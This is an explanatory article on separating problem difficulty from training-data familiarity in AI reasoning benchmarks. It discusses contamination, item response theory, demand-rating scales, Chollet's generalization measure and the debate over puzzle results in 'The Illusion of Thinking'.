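# Separating problem difficulty from training-data familiarity in reasoning benchmarks

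## How a benchmark score mixes difficulty with familiarity

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run a model on the questions, average the results, and use the average to compare models or track progress over time. A reasoning benchmark's questions are meant to require several steps of working, not just the recall of a fact. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a program marks each answer by checking the final number against a key. Other reasoning benchmarks reuse problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, or ask graduate-level science questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cite such tests as evidence of reasoning, while the figure they report is usually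 just the share of final answers that were correct.

A benchmark score has more than one possible cause. A language model, which is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, may fail a question because the question is hard or because its training data included few like it. It may succeed because it works through the steps well or because the same question, or a very similar one, appeared many times in its training data. Difficulty here means how much work or skill a problem requires, regardless of whether the solver has encountered it or a similar problem before. Familiarity means how much relevant material the training data included, from the exact question to examples of the same general kind of task.

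### How training makes some questions familiar

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text split into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Because nobody has to label the text by hand, companies could scrape almost anything on the internet, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The model's cutoff date is when this collection stops. A question first published after the cutoff cannot be in the pretraining text, though very similar questions can.

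The model then undergoes further training, much of it by reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Because the model also learns from these tasks, the term "training corpus" covers both them and the scraped text. Developers may add newer material at this stage, so a cutoff date doesn't reliably rule out exposure to later material.

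A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Nwadike and colleagues explain that these steps help because the network runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so the computation in a single pass does not grow with the demands of the problem. By writing, the model can record a partial result, read it back and continue from there for as many steps as the problem takes. They cite an idealized analysis by Merrill and Sabharwal of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In this analysis, a transformer that can write *t(n)* steps on an input of length *n* can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, *t(n)* steps.

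A model that can work out a problem may still have reached a given correct answer another way. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to work through several steps to answer its fourth question, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern to answer its 10,001st, which they compare to muscle memory. Both models would get the same score for the same correct answer.

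Hardt illustrates this with two students, a weaker one who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not. Anyone who wants to hire the better student has to adjust for the preparation. Hardt proposes training every model a little further on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all of them are equally prepared. This makes the ranking fairer, but it does not show how much of any one model's original score came from preparation.

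### Two causes, one average

Both easy and hard questions can be common or rare in training data. Adding 17 and 25 is easy, and similar sums appear in many texts. Putting five made-up words in order of their third letters is also easy, but few texts contain that exercise. A proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is hard to find from scratch, yet thousands of textbooks contain one. A new olympiad problem that resembles no earlier problem is both hard and rare.

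Suppose model A's accuracy depends only on difficulty, and it correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, however common they are. Model B's accuracy depends only on familiarity, and it correctly answers 90% of common questions and 30% of rare ones, however hard they are.

| | Common in training | Rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | A: 90%, B: 90% | A: 90%, B: 30% |
| **Hard** | A: 30%, B: 90% | A: 30%, B: 30% |

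Suppose a benchmark contains only easy, common questions and hard, rare ones, the top left and bottom right cells of the table. If a fraction *p* of the questions is easy and common, both models score 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 + 60*p*, percent. Their scores are therefore equal for every value of *p*. With an even split, for example, both score 60%.

Breaking the score down by difficulty does not help either. Both models score 90% on the easy half of the questions and 30% on the hard half, so an analyst may well conclude that difficulty caused both drops. That is true for A, but B would do well on hard problems that its training had covered.

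Suppose hardness lowers a model's score by *a* points, rarity lowers it by *b* points, and the two effects add up. Such a benchmark shows only the sum, *a* + *b* = 60. The split is 60 and 0 for model A and 0 and 60 for model B, and a split of 45 and 15 would fit just as well. Ten thousand more questions from the same two cells would measure the sum more precisely but would not reveal the split. The effects also don't have to add up. A third model might lose its 60 points only on questions that are both hard and rare, and it would produce the same results. These models differ only in how they perform in the two empty cells. For example, on easy rare questions A scores 90% and B scores 30%.

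There is evidence that published benchmarks lean the same way as this one, though less strongly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of demand. Most of the scales concern kinds of skill and knowledge, but one, atypicality, concerns how uncommon a task is, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. They included it because a model may succeed on a question by having memorized it. Across the collection, atypicality correlated highly with the other demands, so questions that required more skill or knowledge also tended to be more unusual. Even with a high correlation, some questions fall in the off-diagonal cells, but not many. The ratings are a language model's judgments of what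 is common, not counts from a training corpus, so they are better evidence of the general tendency than of its size.

Even when questions differ only in difficulty, a benchmark's average score depends on its mix of easy and hard questions. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a set of points on a scale from easy to hard, and its score as the model's average success rate over those points. Two models that do equally well on easy questions but differ widely on hard ones will look nearly tied if most of the questions are easy. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 10 were markedly uneven, meaning that the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full range to be evenly spread. The score depends in the same way on the mix of common and rare questions, but it is harder to place questions on that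 scale. Sun and colleagues place each question according to which models solve it, using a panel of 12 models in most domains. A question that all 12 fail because their training data contained nothing like it would be placed at the hard end, next to questions that are hard in themselves.

### The score as a forecast

This matters because people read a benchmark score as a forecast for problems that nobody has tested. A company that needs to process unusual but simple forms might see that models A and B both score 60% and pick the cheaper one, even though A would get 90% of those forms right and B would get 30%.

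Zhou and colleagues give the real example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that averaged 79.8% on AIME problems. They argue that this average doesn't support an informed estimate of how the model will do on a single problem from the same exam, even if one knows whether the problem is very easy or very hard, and that it poorly predicts performance on other mathematics benchmarks. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people do with a general-purpose model. The problems people give it may differ in difficulty from test problems in the same field, and nobody can test every task in advance.

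The objection is older than reasoning models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) criticized benchmarks that researchers presented as measures of general ability in language or vision. They compared these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. They argued that any such collection is finite and specific, so it can't support claims about general ability. They did not deny that benchmarks are useful.

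Hardt accepts most of the criticisms but points out that benchmarks have worked. In the 2010s, when image recognition was the main contest, models largely kept their rankings from one set of images to another, even though their accuracy figures changed. Hardt attributes this partly to researchers training the competing models on the same known data. Researchers testing models now neither know nor control what each model was trained on.

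Benchmark scores can still have large consequences. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long slump in interest and funding, and that a single result on an image benchmark in 2012 helped end it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long ago because they cannot observe traits such as intelligence or conscientiousness directly to check whether a test measures them. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. A benchmark whose scores mostly reflect familiarity has poor construct validity as a test of reasoning, even if every question is sound and every answer in the key is correct.

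*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of whether language model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. It began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that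 companies released outside conferences.

The review did not count cases of contamination, the presence of test questions or their equivalents in the training corpus, because its coding scheme had no item for it. It recommends that benchmark creators test for contamination, hold some questions back, and check whether their source material is already in common training corpora. Around four in ten benchmarks reused older material. One passage gives 42.6% for data from existing benchmarks, and another gives 38.2% for earlier benchmarks and human exams together. This reuse is a reason to worry about contamination, because older questions have had longer to spread. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process that requires no leak. When many groups work for years to raise scores on one test, the methods that survive are the ones that suit that test. In a worked example, they judge GSM8K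 a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in its scores.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped 8 benchmarks for technical reasons, and asked whether tests of the same ability rank models more alike than tests of different abilities do. For reasoning and knowledge, they often do not. A statistical model that gave each language model a single ability score for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark predicted its answers about as well as one that used two separate scores. A high rank on a reasoning benchmark may therefore reflect much the same thing as a high rank on a knowledge benchmark. Two limitations weaken this result. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, some general ability may raise all scores and hide a real difference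 between reasoning and knowledge. Many of their prompts also told the model to reply with only a label or a number, which may have prevented the written steps that reasoning models depend on.

### Two routes to an answer

Researchers have used two methods to fill the table's empty cells, which correlations between whole benchmarks cannot fill. The first is to inspect the model's training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared strings of text, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. Such a search gives direct evidence of familiarity, but it covers only data that researchers can access, and outsiders can rarely access the full training corpus of a commercial model.

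The second way is to compare matched questions, which requires no access to the corpus. Researchers take a published question, build or find another that demands the same work but is less likely to have appeared in the training data, and compare the scores on the two. In the table, this means moving from the left column to the right within one row. In the easy row, model A would lose nothing and model B would lose 60 points. If the new question is even slightly harder, part of the drop comes from the added difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

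## What makes a problem hard

A comparison of matched questions is valid only if both take the same work to solve, so researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on familiarity. They could measure the number of steps in a solution, the amount of search, or the length of the shortest solution. They could also measure people's accuracy or speed, or how much text a reasoning model writes before it answers. These measures often rank the same two problems differently, and familiarity affects most of them.

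### Steps, search and short solutions

Two old puzzles show how much the measures can differ. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

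| | Moves in a solution | Possible arrangements | Simple repeating routine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hanoi, 5 disks** | 31 | 243 | Yes |
| **Hanoi, 15 disks** | 32,767 | about 14 million | Yes |
| **River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2** | 11 | at most 128 | No |
| **River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for 4** | 197 | at most 3 × 10⁶⁰ | Yes |

The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements. In River Crossing with n actor-agent pairs, each person and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2²ⁿ⁺¹ arrangements, though the rules forbid many of them. A boat for four makes even the 100-pair puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across, with each actor always beside their own agent.

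The number of steps a puzzle requires doesn't depend on the training data, but a solver who remembers some results can skip steps. Someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144, for example, doesn't need to do the multiplication. Longer versions of a problem, such as sums with more digits or Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks, also tend to be rarer. An experimenter who adds disks to make the puzzle harder is therefore probably making it less familiar too.

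The amount of search is the number of alternatives a solver has to try, and it depends on the method. For a maze, one can count the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver who knows the usual routine does not need to search. Familiarity with a method can therefore eliminate the search that this measure counts.

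The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle can mean the fewest moves or the shortest program that prints the moves. By the second definition, a puzzle with 15 disks is barely harder than one with 5, because the same few lines of code solve both. Program length doesn't account for how hard the program is to find. It also depends on the programming language, since a language with a built-in Hanoi command would need only one line. A routine that a model learned in training works much like a built-in command, so this measure of difficulty also depends on familiarity.

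### Human results and reasoning tokens

Exam designers often judge a question's difficulty by the share of people who get it right. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that in classical test theory, the older statistical approach to exams, this share measures how easy the question is for a particular group. The share depends on what that group has practised, and people's practice differs from a model's. Tying a shoelace is familiar to almost everyone but hard to learn from text, while few people have read as many textbook proofs as a language model has. The time people need to solve a problem has the same weakness, because practice makes them faster.

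That difference makes human results a useful outside check. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. If the 2025 exam was easier, added difficulty cannot explain the models' drop, and a likelier cause is that problems from the 2024 exam leaked into their training data. The check is loose because different students take the exam each year, and the 2025 group may have been stronger.

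One possible measure of a problem's difficulty is the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering. Palod, Stechly and colleagues tested this measure in *Performative Thinking?* (2025), using mazes for which they knew the true amount of search. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of how the A* algorithm solved it. On new mazes from the same generator, the length of the model's written steps roughly followed the number of A* operations. On mazes from a generator with a different style, the relationship disappeared, and *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02. On empty grids, the easiest case, the model found a valid route in only 5 of 100 attempts and sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depended on how close a maze was to the training data, not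 on how much search it needed. This result may not apply to commercial reasoning models, because they learn mostly from whether their final answers are right, while this model learned to imitate search records.

The evidence that reasoning length tracks difficulty is more favourable in larger models. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sorted questions into three groups by a model's success rate and found longer reasoning on the harder groups, although shorter attempts at any one question did better. Success rate depends on both difficulty and familiarity, so this result can't separate them. *Critical Thinking* (2025) used a cleaner task, in which models traced a simple machine as it moved from state to state. The reasoning length that gave the best accuracy rose strongly with the number of moves to trace and hardly at all with the number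 of states the machine had.

Token counts also stop being a reliable measure of difficulty when problems get too hard. Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote more as puzzles grew, then wrote less near the size at which the models began to fail. A short answer may therefore come from an easy problem or from one far beyond the model's ability.

### Estimating difficulty from answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids choosing a measure in advance. It takes a table of right and wrong answers and estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. Its two-parameter formula is:

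P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

P(correct) is the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. The model's ability is *θ* (theta), and the question's difficulty is *b*, on the same scale. When *θ* equals *b*, the probability is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, is a positive number that sets how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With *a* = 1, a model one unit above *b* answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 27% of the time. With *a* = 2, these figures become 88% and 12%.

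The formula has no term for exposure, so the effect of exposure shows up in the estimate of *b*. For example, suppose a hard question has *b* = 2 and *a* = 1, and three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, estimated from other questions. If none has seen the question, their chances of answering it correctly are 5%, 12% and 27%. If all three saw it in training, and this helped each as much as 3 extra units of ability would, their chances become 50%, 73% and 88%. An unseen question with *b* = −1 would produce the same chances, so the method would estimate the hard question's difficulty as −1 instead of 2.

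If familiarity with a question helps every model by the same amount *c*, the difference between a model's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *b* changes from *θ* − *b* to *θ* + *c* − *b*, or *θ* − (*b* − *c*). We can therefore estimate only *b* − *c* from the answers. If every model had memorized the answer and got it right, the best-fitting *b* would fall without limit. The error can also go the other way, giving a simple but unfamiliar question a high *b*.

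### When exposure is unequal

Exposure is easier to detect when only some models have seen the question. Suppose two models both have ability 0, and only one has seen a question with *b* = 2. That model has a 73% chance of answering correctly, while the other has a 12% chance. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when a question is easier for one test-taker or group than for another of equal ability. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) treats a contaminated question as a case of this. A single right answer could be luck, so detecting exposure requires pooling results from many models or many questions.

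The usual test compares models exposed to a benchmark with unexposed ones, adjusting for ability. Xiao and Cheng first grouped models by whether they were recent enough to have trained on each benchmark, and estimated ability from the other benchmarks. This mostly failed. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, 9 benchmarks had no model old enough to be unexposed. In a larger set of 69 models, the few unexposed ones were old and weak, and no exposed models matched them in ability. The estimated effect on GSM8K was +1.724 with one way of averaging and −0.777 with another, so its direction was unclear. They got a stable estimate only with a benchmark released midway through the models' dates, where the two groups overlapped in ability.

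They then compared each model's scores on original questions and on paraphrases. To check the method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after a correction, while models trained only on legitimate practice data showed almost no difference. For 47 public models on four benchmarks, the median difference was zero, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets of questions (a correlation of 0.997).

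Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination mostly raises all models' scores and seldom changes their ranking. Their evidence is stronger for the claim about ranking. Because some paraphrases are harder for every model, their correction subtracts the gap that an unmodified Llama 2 model shows. On the HellaSwag benchmark, that gap was about 21 points. But the subtraction also removes any exposure that Llama 2 shares with the other models, so the corrected figures can't be used to measure how much all the models gained together.

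Even a clear case of differential item functioning may have nothing to do with exposure. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions. Two versions of the model Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers overall, and by 4 on a set of 250 questions about humorous changes to names. Yet within that set, one version did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. The most likely cause is a preference for certain answer letters. Translation can matter too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses differential item functioning to look for questions that behave differently in different language versions of a benchmark. Differential item functioning is a reason to check for unequal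 exposure, but other evidence is needed to confirm that exposure was unequal.

### Several abilities and several demands

The formula above gives each model one ability, but a question may require several. *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, extends the method to multiple abilities. It estimates each question's difficulty and how well the question separates models on each ability. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to test general reasoning and ten meant to test safety. Without any information about which benchmark was which, the method found two main dimensions that matched reasoning and safety, and found them again when Ai2 repeated the analysis.

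Some benchmarks did not measure what their labels suggested. BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, tracked reasoning much more closely than safety. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride, and a model that loses track of who is who can fail without relying on a stereotype. The copyright questions in HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, were much less related to safety than its other questions.

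Familiarity may have had an effect even though BenchMIRT did not find a dimension for it. The method can separate two influences only if they vary differently across models. If the models that reason best also saw the most reasoning questions in training, the method would attribute both advantages to reasoning.

ADeLe, a framework from Zhou and colleagues, rates questions on 18 demand scales before any model answers them. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with written examples for every level. A hard question that every model has memorized gets a high rating for reasoning and a low one for atypicality. On the atypicality scale, "What is 2 + 2?" gets a 0. An olympiad problem about products of differences is very hard but gets a 2 because similar problems are in circulation. A logic puzzle with five speakers, some of whom always lie, gets a 4, and a request to design 20 Formula 1 circuits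 in the shapes of constellations gets the top rating.

The scale does not separate the two causes perfectly. Adding two five-digit numbers rates a 2 and adding 16- and 17-digit numbers rates a 3, but the rarer sum also takes more work. GPT-4o's ratings across the scales had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. For atypicality, though, the people and the model could share a wrong idea of what is common.

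Another scale, volume, measures how long a competent person would need to finish the task, and each level takes about ten times as long as the one below. Zhou and colleagues separate volume from reasoning because a test can become harder just by getting longer. A model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though no sum is harder than the others.

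The scales also define ability without reference to other models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues kept the questions on which no other demand had a higher level than that knowledge, fitted a curve of success rate against level, and found the level at which the curve crossed 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3. The model got 62% of the questions it was measured on right. If a test-maker repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. In item response theory, by contrast, the estimates depend on which other models took the test.

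Atypicality can still affect these curves. They include only questions whose atypicality is no higher than their level on the demand under study, so a level 1 question can have an atypicality of at most 1, while a level 5 question can have any. Some of the drop in success at high levels may therefore come from rarer questions.

### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) tried to express what a task demands and what a system already knows in the same unit, the length of a computer program. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

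The definitions use algorithmic complexity. *H*(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s*, and *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when it has *r* to work from. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that does well enough on the test, *Train* the shortest program that does best on the training examples, and *S₀* the system before training. At training step *t*, the system is *Sₜ* and it receives *dataₜ*. In this notation:

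Generalization difficulty = *H*(*Sol* | *Train*) / *H*(*Sol*)

Priors = (*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | *S₀*)) / *H*(*Sol*)

Experience = the sum over all steps *t* of (*H*(*Sol* | *Sₜ*) − *H*(*Sol* | *Sₜ*, *dataₜ*)) / *H*(*Sol*)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the test solution missing from the simplest program that fits the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution the system starts with. Experience is the total amount by which the data at each step shortens the part of the solution the system still lacks, so a repeated example adds nothing once the system has absorbed it.

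Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The shortest rule that fits them is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. The task has some generalization difficulty because the shortest program that fits the training points fails on the test point.

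Suppose, using invented numbers, that *Sol* is 100 bits long and getting from *Train* to *Sol* takes 40 more bits. The generalization difficulty is then 0.4. If the system contains 70 of the 100 bits before training, its priors are 0.7. If one training example then supplies 20 new bits, another supplies 10 and a third repeats the first, its experience is 0.3. Chollet's measure of intelligence rises with skill and generalization difficulty, and falls as the sum of priors and experience rises. This sum is close to a formal definition of familiarity, meaning how much of the solution a system had or received before the test.

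Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no program can compute *H* in general, or even estimate it to within a fixed error. The result also depends on the programming language. Suppose a task's generalization difficulty is 1/100 in one language, and every program is a million bits longer in another. In the second language, the task's difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so it goes from nearly the lowest possible value to nearly the highest. Gurevich thinks the formulas are best taken as inspiration.

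Generalization difficulty is especially hard to calculate for language models. An analyst would need the full training corpus and the shortest program for something as broad as school mathematics, and would have to decide whether pretraining counts as priors or as experience. Chollet accepted that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. Generalization difficulty has not been calculated even for ARC, Chollet's own benchmark of visual puzzles. Chollet planned to estimate it from how well people did on the puzzles, so the estimate would have the same limits as other measures based on human results.

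### Thirty-one moves and eleven

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and two other puzzles, using a program to check every move. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It typically made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but only about 4 in River Crossing. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

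This explanation fits the failed puzzle poorly because puzzles of this size are not rare, though actors and agents may be an unusual way to tell the story. The classic version has three pairs and a boat for two, and puzzle books usually tell it about jealous couples. A well-known variant with three missionaries and three cannibals also takes 11 crossings.

Lawsen (2025) objects in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A fixed rule gives each next move in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing the solver has to choose who gets into the boat and check that nobody breaks the rules on either bank. At the start there are 21 possible boatloads of one or two people, while no position in the Tower of Hanoi allows more than three moves.

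Shojaee and colleagues reply that the search space is still much smaller in the 11-move puzzle than in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, where models begin to fail. The counts support this, since the puzzle has at most 128 arrangements with three pairs, while Hanoi has 243 with five disks and 6,561 with eight. But the size of the search space matters only if the solver has to search, and a solver that knows the Hanoi rule doesn't have to. Models may find Hanoi easier because its rule is simple, because they saw the rule many times in training, or both. Lawsen's objection therefore weakens the case that rarity caused the River Crossing failure, but it doesn't rule out familiarity as the reason for the success on Hanoi.

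Lawsen also points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study counted failures on those puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. Lawsen further argues that long Hanoi solutions ran into output limits, real or perceived, since some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, in a small number of trials. That program is common in textbooks, so a model could have recalled it.

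Shojaee and colleagues answer that the errors come too early for output limits to explain them. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Models given the solution procedure still broke down at about the same size. On large towers, they therefore seem to have trouble carrying out a long procedure without a slip, rather than finding the procedure. None of this explains the failure on three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution that fits easily into any output limit.

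Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, limiting River Crossing to puzzles that have solutions. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size in the 11-move puzzle, or with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. In this puzzle, tight constraints predicted failure much better than length did. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so output limits were at most part of the problem.

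Gemini's success shows that reasoning models of 2025 could solve the smaller River Crossing puzzles. It does not show why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, because the two models differ in both ability and training data. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* presents the ADeLe results as settling such disputes, on the grounds that claims about AI reasoning conflict because the tests demand different levels of the same abilities. Applying that explanation here would require showing that River Crossing with three pairs demands higher levels of those abilities than Tower of Hanoi with five disks, and the measures disagree about that.

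Shojaee and colleagues accept that nobody can rank different puzzles by difficulty for a model without knowing its training data, and say they mainly compare sizes of the same puzzle. This avoids comparing moves in the Tower of Hanoi with boat trips in a river-crossing puzzle, but it does not hold familiarity constant. A ten-disk tower is probably rarer in the training data than a three-disk one, and the researchers had no counts of either.

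## What makes a problem familiar to a model

A researcher who wants to count how often the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi appeared in a model's training data first has to decide what counts as an appearance. The data may contain the exact puzzle, a retelling with monks and golden disks, versions with fewer disks, or other puzzles that a simple routine solves. All of these make the puzzle more familiar to the model, but not all of them make it a bad test.

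### Levels of familiarity

The answer to the question "A baker fills 6 trays with a dozen rolls each and sells 50. How many rolls are left?" is 22. Training can make this question familiar at six levels.

| Level | Example | In a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact question** | The same question, word for word | Remove |
| **Equivalent question** | "Six trays hold twelve buns each. How many remain after the baker sells 50?" | Remove |
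| **Template** | "A printer fills 8 boxes with a dozen cards each and sells 70. How many cards are left?" | Remove if the claim goes beyond this template |
| **Kind of task** | Other word problems with a few steps of arithmetic | Keep |
| **Background knowledge** | A dozen is 12 | Keep |
| **Likelihood of the answer as text** | If the baker sold 52, the answer would be 20, a more common number in text than 22 | Keep equal across the questions compared |

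A model that has seen the exact question in training can give the answer without doing any arithmetic. Seeing an equivalent question (a semantic duplicate) can have the same effect, so a fair test should exclude both. Familiarity with the template is a borderline case. Practice on thousands of questions about trays and boxes may teach a model when to multiply and when to subtract, or it may only teach the model where the numbers go in that template.

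It is legitimate for a model to practise word problems and learn what a dozen is. Students prepare for exams the same way, and every question requires some earlier knowledge, if only to read it. But such practice can still mislead people about how far a skill extends. For example, a model that decodes one well-known cipher has a real skill but may not be able to decode others.

The likelihood of the answer is separate from whether the model has seen the question. A language model learns which strings of text are common, and this can pull it towards a common answer even when a rarer one is correct. Every answer has some likelihood, so a test can balance this influence but can't remove it.

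### Counting in an open corpus

The most direct way to measure familiarity is to count how often a problem's terms appear in the model's training corpus, which requires that the developers have published it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) used GPT-J-6B, which was trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. They counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, then gave the model a few solved examples and asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50.

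The performance gap is the accuracy on the tenth of numbers most frequent in the training data minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, with a gap of 77.6 points. On additions, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, so these figures are out of date, but they are still hard to interpret.

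Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the gap. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, so difficulty may explain part of it. Neighbouring numbers make a fairer comparison. The model scored over 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23, even though the rarer numbers in the study appeared millions of times.

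The gap disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 solved examples, it got every conversion right, so there could be no gap even if frequency still mattered, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

### Substitutes for a secret corpus

When a model's training corpus is secret, researchers use public data to estimate how often something appears in it. The closest substitute is a sample of web text such as C4, though a company's own mix of web pages, books and forum posts may be quite different. Researchers have also estimated the frequency of chess positions from databases of recorded games, and the frequency of languages from their numbers of speakers. However, common chess positions may also be easier to play, and some widely spoken languages have little text online.

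*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counted each programming language's public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It gave five models the same 80 problems in common languages and in five deliberately exotic ones. The best models solved all 80 in Python, which had 684,596 projects. No model solved more than 11.2% in any exotic language, which had between 11 and 2,028 projects each.

Rarity is only one possible cause, because the exotic languages are also hard to use. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. All five languages can express any computation, as Sharma and Chopra point out, but a solution may take more work to write in some languages than in others. The project counts also don't predict which of the exotic languages models handle best. The top score was 11.2% in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, and 6.2% in Brainfuck, which has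 2,028.

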